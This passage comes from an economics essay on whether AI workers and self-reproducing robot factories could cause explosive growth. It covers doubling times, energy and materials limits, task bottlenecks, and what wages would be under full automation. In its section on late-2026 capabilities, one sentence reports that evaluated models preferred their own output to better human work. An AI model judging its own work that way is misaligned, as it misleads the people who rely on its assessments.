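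The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build a wide range of structures. Forethought expects this because small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats a doubling time of days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast growth could be. These examples show that it is physically possible for some things to double this fast. But flies eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, whereas a self-reproducing industry would have to start with ore.

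### The first doublings of robots

The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. Forethought used two methods to estimate that fully automated factories could double their number in about a year, using today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much as its capital was worth. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four.

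The second method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched an unusually good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. It would cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

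Both methods measure a payback time, which equals the doubling time only if the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out. With the rates of reinvestment and wear assumed in the previous section, a one-year payback means growth of 30 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.6 years. The $5.4 trillion figure for manufacturing also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Forethought's appendix ends with "a few years", which fits these corrections better than the one year in its main text.

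Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all had doubling times of about two years, but each of those industries could draw workers and materials from a much larger economy. Robot makers could do the same at first by converting existing factories. But firms had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote in May 2025. Matching the number of people on Earth would take about 16 doublings, or 16 years if the number of robots doubled every year and more than 40 if it doubled every 2.6 years.

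### How quickly the doublings could shorten

Forethought expects each doubling in the number of robots to take less time than the last, because products usually get cheaper as firms make more of them. If robots cost half as much, the same output buys twice as many, and the doubling time halves. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while capacity has risen more than 100,000-fold, so the price halved about every 2.2 doublings of capacity. Forethought estimates that the cost of robots would halve every one to five doublings.

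This growth is also hyperbolic, but it comes from cheaper machines instead of better-fed families. The table starts with a doubling time of one year and covers a billion-fold expansion, which is Forethought's estimate of the growth from 100,000 robots to the most that Earth could power.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Years for a billion-fold expansion | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
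| 1 | 2 | under a second |
| 3 | 6 | 9 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 6 days |
| 10 | 17.5 | 6 weeks |

A doubling time of less than a second is physically absurd for a factory, so the cost curves must flatten long before that point. The last row is outside Forethought's range but may be the most relevant. In Forethought's own collection of studies, some chemical and energy industries need up to 10 doublings to halve their costs, and robot factories would depend on both industries. Forethought acknowledges that any essential equipment that gets cheaper slowly could hold back everything else. Even solar power, a famous success, took almost fifty years to go through its 17 doublings.

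### Memory chips and money

Some limits affect how fast an AI workforce can grow, and others affect how large it can become. A shortage of memory chips delays the next doubling only until manufacturers build more plants, while the fixed amount of sunlight that reaches Earth limits the workforce's eventual size. The limits on speed will matter first. Memory is the bottleneck for chip production now, and electricity could become a tighter limit before 2030.

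AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and Li and Bye base their count of future agents on projected shipments of it. Packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, is also scarce. Epoch AI notes that output can grow only if all suppliers expand together. The companies that make memory for AI also supply it for phones, cars and game consoles, and demand from AI raised prices in all of those industries in 2025. Diverting memory from phones can help AI for a while, but eventually total memory production has to grow.

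Money isn't yet the main obstacle. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to make up to $740 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). That is about 80 percent more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing.

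But spending can't rise by 80 percent a year for long. At that rate, these four firms would be investing almost $8 trillion a year by 2030, about a quarter of the current US economy. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product in early 2026, twice its earlier share, and six more doublings would take it to 90 percent. So far AI has grown by taking a larger share of the economy's resources. Once that share stops rising, computing can grow only as fast as the economy grows and chips improve, though AI workers could have made the economy grow faster by then.

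### Electricity

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the main constraints include delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support.

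The projection implies that computing capacity could grow about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold now. Three quarters of the projected increase is about 44 gigawatts of continuous power. The AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so power for AI could rise about fivefold by the end of 2030. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each watt therefore did about a third more computing every year, and the 1.9-fold rate assumes that this continues.

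That would still double the hardware for AI workers roughly every 13 months. The forecast is also based on current policies, and firms could exceed it by paying more for power. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI judged that existing trends in computing and energy could continue to 2030, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

Supplying enough electricity becomes much harder over a longer period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the hardware for running AI could grow 10,000-fold in a decade. If it started at 10 gigawatts and computing per watt rose by a third every year, it would need about 5,600 gigawatts by the end of the decade. This is more than a quarter of the energy people now use in all forms, and about 50 times the IEA's figure for data centres in 2030. Computing can keep its recent pace for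 ten years only if electricity generation grows faster than it ever has in a large economy. Building that much generating capacity would probably require robots.

### Construction time

A factory usually takes one or two years to build, although very ambitious projects have taken less than one. This delay matters more as growth gets faster. If an economy doubles every month and a factory takes a year to build, the economy doubles 12 times before the factory opens, so builders must size the factory for an economy 4,096 times as large as when they started.

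With all output reinvested and no wear, the required output per unit of capital each year is

0.69 / D × 2^(L/D)

where D is the doubling time and L is the construction time, both in years. The table converts this into the time in which a machine must earn back its cost.

| Doubling time | Payback needed if construction is instant | Payback needed if construction takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
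| 1 year | 17 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 9 weeks |
| 3 months | 4 months | 8 days |
| 1 month | 6 weeks | 15 minutes |

Doubling every year or two is therefore compatible with ordinary construction times, but the monthly doubling in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* would require firms to finish construction within weeks. Robots working around the clock could shorten construction considerably, though concrete would still need to harden and equipment would still need testing.

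Individual projects can grow faster than this calculation allows. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Data centres can grow this fast because they draw builders, turbines and steel from the rest of the economy, which doesn't have to double at the same time.

### Permission to build

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

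These votes are stronger evidence that local opposition can delay growth than that it can cap it, because a developer refused in one town can try another town, state or country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster because they could ignore environmental rules and force people to save more. Fear of falling behind them could lead democracies to override local objections. But the objections came when data centres used a small share of the world's electricity. An industry that doubled every year would need many times as many sites, power lines and mines within a decade, in places where people already live. Public opposition could therefore slow growth well before land or materials ran short.

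### Materials, sunlight and heat

Raw materials are more likely to limit how fast an AI workforce grows than how large it can get. People have used only a tiny fraction of Earth's accessible iron, copper, aluminium and silicon, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds hardly any case in which they exhausted a valuable mineral. Forethought adds that substitution and better mining have always prevented resource shortages from capping economic growth. The human body also shows that something with a person's physical abilities can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. These are good reasons to doubt that minerals will run out, but weaker evidence that mining could keep up with much faster growth, because the historical record comes from economies that took 15 years or more to double.

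Energy sets a firmer limit on size. People use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that capturing the light falling on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times current use. This assumes that panels convert nearly all the light into useful energy. At about 20 percent efficiency, they would have to cover 5 percent of Earth's surface, slightly more than the area of North America.

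Forethought goes further and assumes that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight. If each robot needed only 100 watts, like a human body, that would power 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 for every person. Collecting that much sunlight with panels of the same efficiency would mean covering a quarter of Earth's surface, nearly as much as all the land. With panels on a much smaller area, an AI workforce might still outnumber people by hundreds to one. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as a hundredfold expansion on Earth would supply, but only after a large industry had been built there.

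Nuclear fusion would avoid the need for land but would add heat to the planet, whereas most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the planet anyway. By the paper's calculation, fusion producing half as much power as Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by tens of degrees. By the same physics, a hundred times today's energy use would warm it by about 1 degree, and fusion power equal to 5 percent of sunlight, Forethought's figure, would warm it by about 5 degrees.

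If growth were fast, we would reach these distant limits soon. Energy use growing by 2 percent a year would take about 230 years to increase a hundredfold. At 30 percent it would take 18 years, and with a doubling every year, less than seven. In Naudé's scenario of 35 percent economic growth under superintelligence, energy use would increase a hundredfold in about 15 years, half the time it would take for the oceans to boil in that scenario. Explosive growth on Earth could therefore last only a decade or two, unless output came to need much less energy.

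## Whether work that still needs people would hold growth back

Even an unlimited supply of chips and robots would not bring unlimited output if some essential work still needed people. That work would be a bottleneck task, meaning that output depends on it and firms can't expand it as fast as everything else. Economists forecast modest growth, while AI researchers forecast much more. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of this gap to disagreement about bottlenecks.

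### Why cheap tasks stop mattering

People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one. He calls the remaining human tasks weak links.

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when prices change. When something gets cheaper, its share of spending grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, because people then don't buy enough more of it to make up for the lower price. When the elasticity between tasks is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a hospital with perfect diagnoses and unlimited drugs can still treat only as many patients as its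 nurses can look after.

Automation then makes a task cheaper and less important to further growth. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving services expand. Aghion and colleagues apply this to AI. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, and growth never accelerates.

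Computers have followed this pattern so far. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income in US private business rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent boom in AI spending. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks, they would have lost 87 percent of the productivity growth since then. So the tasks machines couldn't do have held growth back, but past growth came largely from finding ways for machines to do them.

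### When 90 percent of tasks become free

Suppose 100 people divide themselves equally among ten equally important tasks, and each person produces one unit. If the elasticity between tasks is one half, output is

output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where each x is the amount of one task. With ten units of every task, output is 10. If machines make nine of the tasks free and unlimited, those nine terms fall to zero. Ten people are still doing the last task, so output rises to 100, ten times its old level. If the other 90 people then move to the last task, output rises to 1,000, or a hundred times its old level.

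Jones and Tonetti use the first calculation, which keeps workers in their current tasks. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the second in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, which moves workers into the tasks that still need people. If f is the share of tasks that still need people and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) in the first calculation and by 1/f times that factor in the second. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

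| Tasks that become free | Workers stay, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers stay, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti get small gains from this formula. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so making everything it does free would raise output by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Free and unlimited cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of output, would add 18 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. But that estimate leaves half the labour force with nothing useful to do. If those people moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent. A programmer may make a poor electrician, so the true figure is probably between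 the two, at least until people retrain.

Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain also has weaknesses. It assumes that machines supply unlimited amounts of the nine automated tasks. They acknowledge that if AI provided only nine times as much work as people now do, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. They also base their elasticity between tasks on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which estimate an elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates include the effect of giving machines new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks must be lower.

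Past automation provides a rough check on the formula for workers who move. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks in US business was done by machines, and got 33 percent for 1950 and 81 percent for 2023. The human share fell from 67 to 19 percent. By the formula, that should have raised the limit that human work places on output about sixfold at an elasticity of 0.3, and about twelvefold at 0.5. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, rose about fivefold, so the lower elasticity fits better, provided ChatGPT's estimates are roughly right. Even at 0.3, cutting the human share from 19 to 2 percent would raise the limit another 25-fold.

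### The last few percent

If machines can never do 5 percent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at about half a percent a year. If machines can do every task, firms can expand output just by building more machines. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, illustrates the difference with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles what each pilot accomplishes, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

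This means that most of the growth from automation comes late, as Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise. The table uses an elasticity of one half and assumes that workers move freely. Each row shows how much output rises when machines take over one more percent of the original tasks.

| Tasks machines already do | Growth from one more percent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 56% |
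| 98% | 300% |

If automation spread at a steady 1 percent of tasks a year, growth would not pass 30 percent until machines did about 92 percent of the work. Modest growth today is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth later. But almost all of that explosive growth depends on automating tasks that nobody has automated yet, and those are probably the hardest to automate.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. The obstacles to automating these tasks differ. Rewiring a building takes dexterity that robots could eventually acquire. Perhaps nobody would want to watch robots play football, but a shortage of footballers wouldn't stop factories from expanding. If people spent most of their income on human performers and carers, measured growth could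 slow even while the production of everything else grew rapidly.

Growth can still explode when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data, which makes machines better at tasks that people do. The tasks complement one another, but machines and people can replace each other within any task. As data and machines accumulate together in the model, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether growth explodes therefore depends mainly on whether machines can eventually do every essential task.

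### How long bottlenecks could delay an acceleration

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation also speeds up invention. In the first, machines keep improving and taking over tasks as they have in US business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. Whether machines will eventually do everything makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

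In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This path starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, faster than the US economy is growing, so the dates are probably too early even if the mechanism is right.

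The first future is less reassuring than it looks. Jones and Tonetti calculate how strongly growth feeds back on itself and get 0.95, where any value above 1 leads to an explosion. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, after a very long transition. The result also depends on ChatGPT's account of the history of automation, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation had happened half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

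In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The two forecasts differ more over how soon machines will remove bottlenecks than over whether bottlenecks matter.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of acceleration in US data. His model combines labour, which grows slowly, with information capital (computers and software), which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, information capital's share of income shrinks, and faster computers eventually stop helping much. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving 10 percent a year, growth exceeded the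 chart's range after about 70 years.

He derived six tests from this model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of them every month, along with other indicators, in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
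| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital's share is rising | Yes, but over 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth passed that rate when capital received about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100. Jones and Tonetti put the share at 42 percent in 2023, which gives almost the same date if the pace holds. Nordhaus also found that consumers had been spending a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, as Baumol's argument predicts,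 but this slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Stanford's tracker covers 12 indicators. As of 1 July 2026, it rated two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. To be rated mild or better, an indicator must be above the 80th percentile of what past variation would produce. Two or three of the 12 should reach that level by chance, so six is a little suggestive, but many of the indicators overlap. The method also counts any trend that has continued since 2010 as evidence. Capital's share of income gets a strong rating because it has kept rising, but that rise began before modern AI. Growth in output and productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, looks ordinary.

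Economic indicators can mislead even when the theory behind them is correct. Stanford dropped the test based on the ratio of capital to output because that ratio would eventually fall in explosive growth, as each machine produced more. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calls a fall in labour's share the "surefire marker" for the adoption of AI agents. But in the middle case that Jones and Tonetti simulate, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, capital's share stays near 37 percent while growth speeds up. A stable labour share is therefore weaker evidence against accelerating growth than it seems.

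Labour's share of private business income fell from 67 percent in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023, on Jones and Tonetti's figures. A broader measure, which Post Labor Investing (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, fell from 58 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 to about 51 percent in late 2025. Today's AI agents can't have caused a decline that mostly came before them. Nordhaus also warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

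His last test may need revisiting. Epoch AI reported in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that official figures miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It estimates that this omission lowers measured annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and could lower it by 2 points by 2028. Correcting the figures would make the AI boom look larger but would not by itself show that AI was replacing workers.

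### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, useful applications take much longer to develop than new AI methods, and people and organisations need longer still to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Crafts estimates that steam, too, raised British productivity only after 1830.

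Slow adoption could prevent explosive growth even if no task needed people permanently. A hundredfold rise in output requires average growth of about 30 percent a year over 18 years, 14 percent over 35 years, or 6 percent over 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition could plausibly take about 30 to 40 years at most, because computing power and software are both improving quickly. Growth over that period would probably average less than 30 percent a year, though it could still exceed that near the end. They add that AI could itself help businesses adjust, which electric motors could not do.

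Laws could also keep people in jobs that machines could do, for instance by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms. Unreliable AI could have the same effect if people had to keep checking it. If a quarter of all tasks still needed people and the elasticity were one third, output could rise only eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this might prevent explosive growth. They doubt that regulation would hold for long, and cite Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home. People smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s despite export bans, and the government had given up by the 1840s. But that precedent concerns the spread of technology between countries, so it is weaker evidence about whether one country can reserve certain jobs for people.

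Erdil and Besiroglu judge each objection unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself, and put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson answers the bottleneck objection by pointing out that his forecast is conditional on AI that can do all human work. Bottlenecks are then a reason to doubt that such AI will arrive soon or that people will let it do everything, but not that growth would be explosive if both happened.

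### What AI could do by late 2026

The best evidence that AI is replacing whole pieces of work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent.

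OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October they completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

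Failures matter more than successes for the bottleneck argument. On the Remote Labor Index, successes rose 16-fold, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. OpenAI's failure rate on longer tasks fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months. If both rates kept falling at the same proportional pace, they would reach 5 percent in about four or five years. That would be very fast compared with past automation, but the remaining failures may be harder to remove, and neither measure covers physical work.

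Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task drawn from the organisation's work, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Judging what is worth doing, and whether someone has done it well, is the kind of weak link Jones describes. But a model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee time, so the results are stronger evidence against full replacement than against higher productivity.

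Economic data show little effect from AI so far. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Construction has added little to GDP partly because most of the money is spent on imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the manufacture of data-centre hardware as global and AI services as more concentrated in the US.

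Furman's estimate mostly measures the cost of building AI, so it gives little information about what AI workers could eventually produce. Employment is a more direct test. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but found that a gap in young workers' employment, which it links to AI, had widened to 19 percent. The evidence so far fits an economy in which AI is improving rapidly at separate tasks but people are still needed to connect them. The early stages would look like this in both Erdil and Besiroglu's account and Jones and Tonetti's.

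### Labour in the AI supply chain

The labour share of the AI supply chain could help distinguish the two accounts earlier, since a steep fall would mean that AI firms could expand without hiring many more people. The measure has to include every supplier, because data centres alone would give the wrong answer. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $35 billion to $60 billion and the cost of running it at about $1 billion a year. Labour accounts for 10 to 20 percent of the running costs. If the building and its equipment lasted five years on average, pay for the people who work there would be only about 1 to 2 percent of the total yearly cost. But if half of all other costs went to workers further up the chain, labour's full share would be about 51 percent.

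The nearest published estimate is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's measure for electronics manufacturing, which traces each dollar through every supplier and calculates the share that goes to capital instead of labour. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without people. The lab finds that this share has stayed flat or fallen slightly, and that the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed why, saying that in a sense nothing is yet fully automated because labour still contributes a lot further down the supply chain.

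This is the most direct evidence against decoupling so far, but the electronics sector includes much besides AI chips, and it excludes the software firms where AI agents do most of their work. AI companies could fill part of that gap by reporting computing costs as a share of research spending, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes. They could calculate this share from accounts they already keep, but a rise would be ambiguous, since a firm might buy more chips without needing fewer researchers.

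The labour share could also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. A chip shortage, for example, would raise suppliers' profits and so reduce labour's share, even if the suppliers employed just as many people. The remaining workers could also still be essential when their share is low. If they earned 2 percent of total income and their number couldn't grow, then at an elasticity of substitution of one half, output could rise no more than 50-fold, however many machines firms built.

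## What people would earn if workers could be manufactured

Workers who received only 2 percent of total income could still be richer than workers are today, if output had grown enough. To see whether people would gain, we have to separate three quantities:

output per person = wages per person + property income per person

The table compares two futures in which machines have raised output per person 100-fold. "Person" means a human being, and property income includes profits, interest and rent.

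| | Today | Wages rise | Wages fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Wages per person | 60 | 200 | 30 |
| Property income per person | 40 | 9,800 | 9,970 |

Wages can fall while output soars because a competitive employer pays for what one more worker adds, which may have little to do with average output. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes how industry made workers the scarce input in place of land, and wages rose about 20-fold. Wages lagged behind output during Engels' pause but later caught up because factories still needed people. If machines could do all work, labour would be no scarcer than machines. That implies a low labour share of income, but the wage also depends on how much an extra machine is worth.

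### Restrepo's limit on wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people would earn in an economy where AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and computing grows without limit. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as the arts, which people value but growth doesn't require. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

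If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes a simple sum:

output = v × (computing + computing that people's work saves)

Here v is the output that one more unit of computing adds. A worker then earns

wage = v × computing needed to replace the worker

Suppose a unit of computing adds $20,000 of output a year, and replacing a nurse takes three units. No hospital would pay a nurse more than $60,000 a year, because it could buy computing instead. Competition keeps the wage from falling below $60,000, because each nurse frees three units of computing to produce that much elsewhere. More computing raises output but not this wage. If 100 nurses were the only workers, they would receive half of all income when there were 300 units of computing, and 1 percent when there were 29,700.

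The limit also applies to supplementary work. Restrepo accepts that patients may prefer a human therapist, but assumes that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. Therapists who charged more than the cost of that computing would lose their patients.

The labour share therefore tends to zero, though it is still far from it. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. By those figures, 8 billion people still have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. If computer capacity doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips has, it would catch up in 11 to 19 years. The comparison assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a brain to do the same work.

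Average wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines that a small group of workers leaves to live without AI and produces what such a group produced before. The rest of the economy loses their contribution, which equals their wages. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the move can't raise it. The wages the group gives up must therefore be at least as large as what it produces alone, and so at least as high as the old wages.

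This result applies to workers as a whole, but particular occupations can still lose. Where computing is scarce, machines take over gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful and automation is limited by software, each advance can displace workers suddenly. When machines become able to do the last task that only workers with a certain skill could do, those workers' pay drops because it had included a premium for scarcity.

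The proof also starts from an economy with no machines, in which workers receive all the output. Real workers use land, buildings and tools, and a group that left would have to rent them at prices set by the AI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this problem for land and other finite resources. In that case, wages could fall, but the total of wages and resource rents would still rise.

### Why Hanson expects wages to collapse

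In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compares human tasks to a landscape and machines to an ocean rising over it. While some tasks still need people, machines can make that work more valuable, so wages may rise. If machines take over every task, most people could no longer live on their wages.

In Hanson's 2001 growth model, once machines can replace people, wages fall as fast as computer prices, which he assumes halve every two years. A $60,000 wage would drop to $1,875 in ten years. Output would meanwhile rise about 90-fold, and if people kept a constant share of all capital, their average property income would rise almost 80-fold.

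Restrepo and Hanson disagree because they assume different returns to scale, meaning how much output grows when every input grows by the same proportion. In Restrepo's model, doubling workers and computing doubles output, so an extra unit of computing is worth the same however cheap chips become. In Hanson's example, doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. Each new machine then adds less than the last, and investors keep buying until a machine's earnings fall in line with its price.

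Cheap robots in one trade lower pay in that trade, but they lower pay everywhere only if something else runs short or changes. Many people reach Hanson's conclusion by a simpler argument, asking why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, answers that electricity would become expensive if a kilowatt-hour could do that much valuable work.

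Hanson's model also allows for services that only people can provide, perhaps because customers gain status from a human servant. If human labour's weight in production fell from 0.25 but such services kept it at 0.05, wages would first drop to a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. At the growth rate he calculates for that case, they would regain their old level in five or six years and then rise with the economy. This contradicts Restrepo's limit, because no amount of computing can replace the person in these services. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses and sailboats hasn't approached zero since motors replaced them. This offers workers limited reassurance, because that spending is now spread over far fewer working horses.

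### When wages rise and when they fall

Trammell's post sorts the possibilities by returns to scale and by how completely machines replace people. The table covers the case where machines are plentiful and technology has stopped making people themselves more productive.

| Doubling every input makes output | Machines still complement people slightly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
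| Less than double | Wages rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Double | Wages rise | Wages stagnate at an unknown level |
| More than double | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The case in the middle row resembles immigration. Newcomers with the same skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once firms have built enough equipment for everyone. If the newcomers have different skills, total pay for existing workers rises, though pay falls in some occupations.

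Natural resources are the main reason to expect the outcome in the top row, because firms can't build more land. If resources take a constant share of income and all technical progress goes into machines, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages rise when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1 divided by that share. At a resource share of 5 percent, the threshold is 20, so wages would rise even if people had only a slight advantage in some kinds of work.

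With perfect replacement, wages fall, but very slowly at today's resource share. The last column shows the growth in output that would cut wages to a twentieth of today's level, undoing the 20-fold rise since the Malthusian era.

| Resource share of income | Wage after output rises 1,000-fold (now = 100) | Rise in output that cuts wages to a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5 trillion trillion-fold |
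| 10% | 46 | 500 billion-fold |
| 25% | 10 | 8,000-fold |
| 50% | 0.1 | 20-fold |

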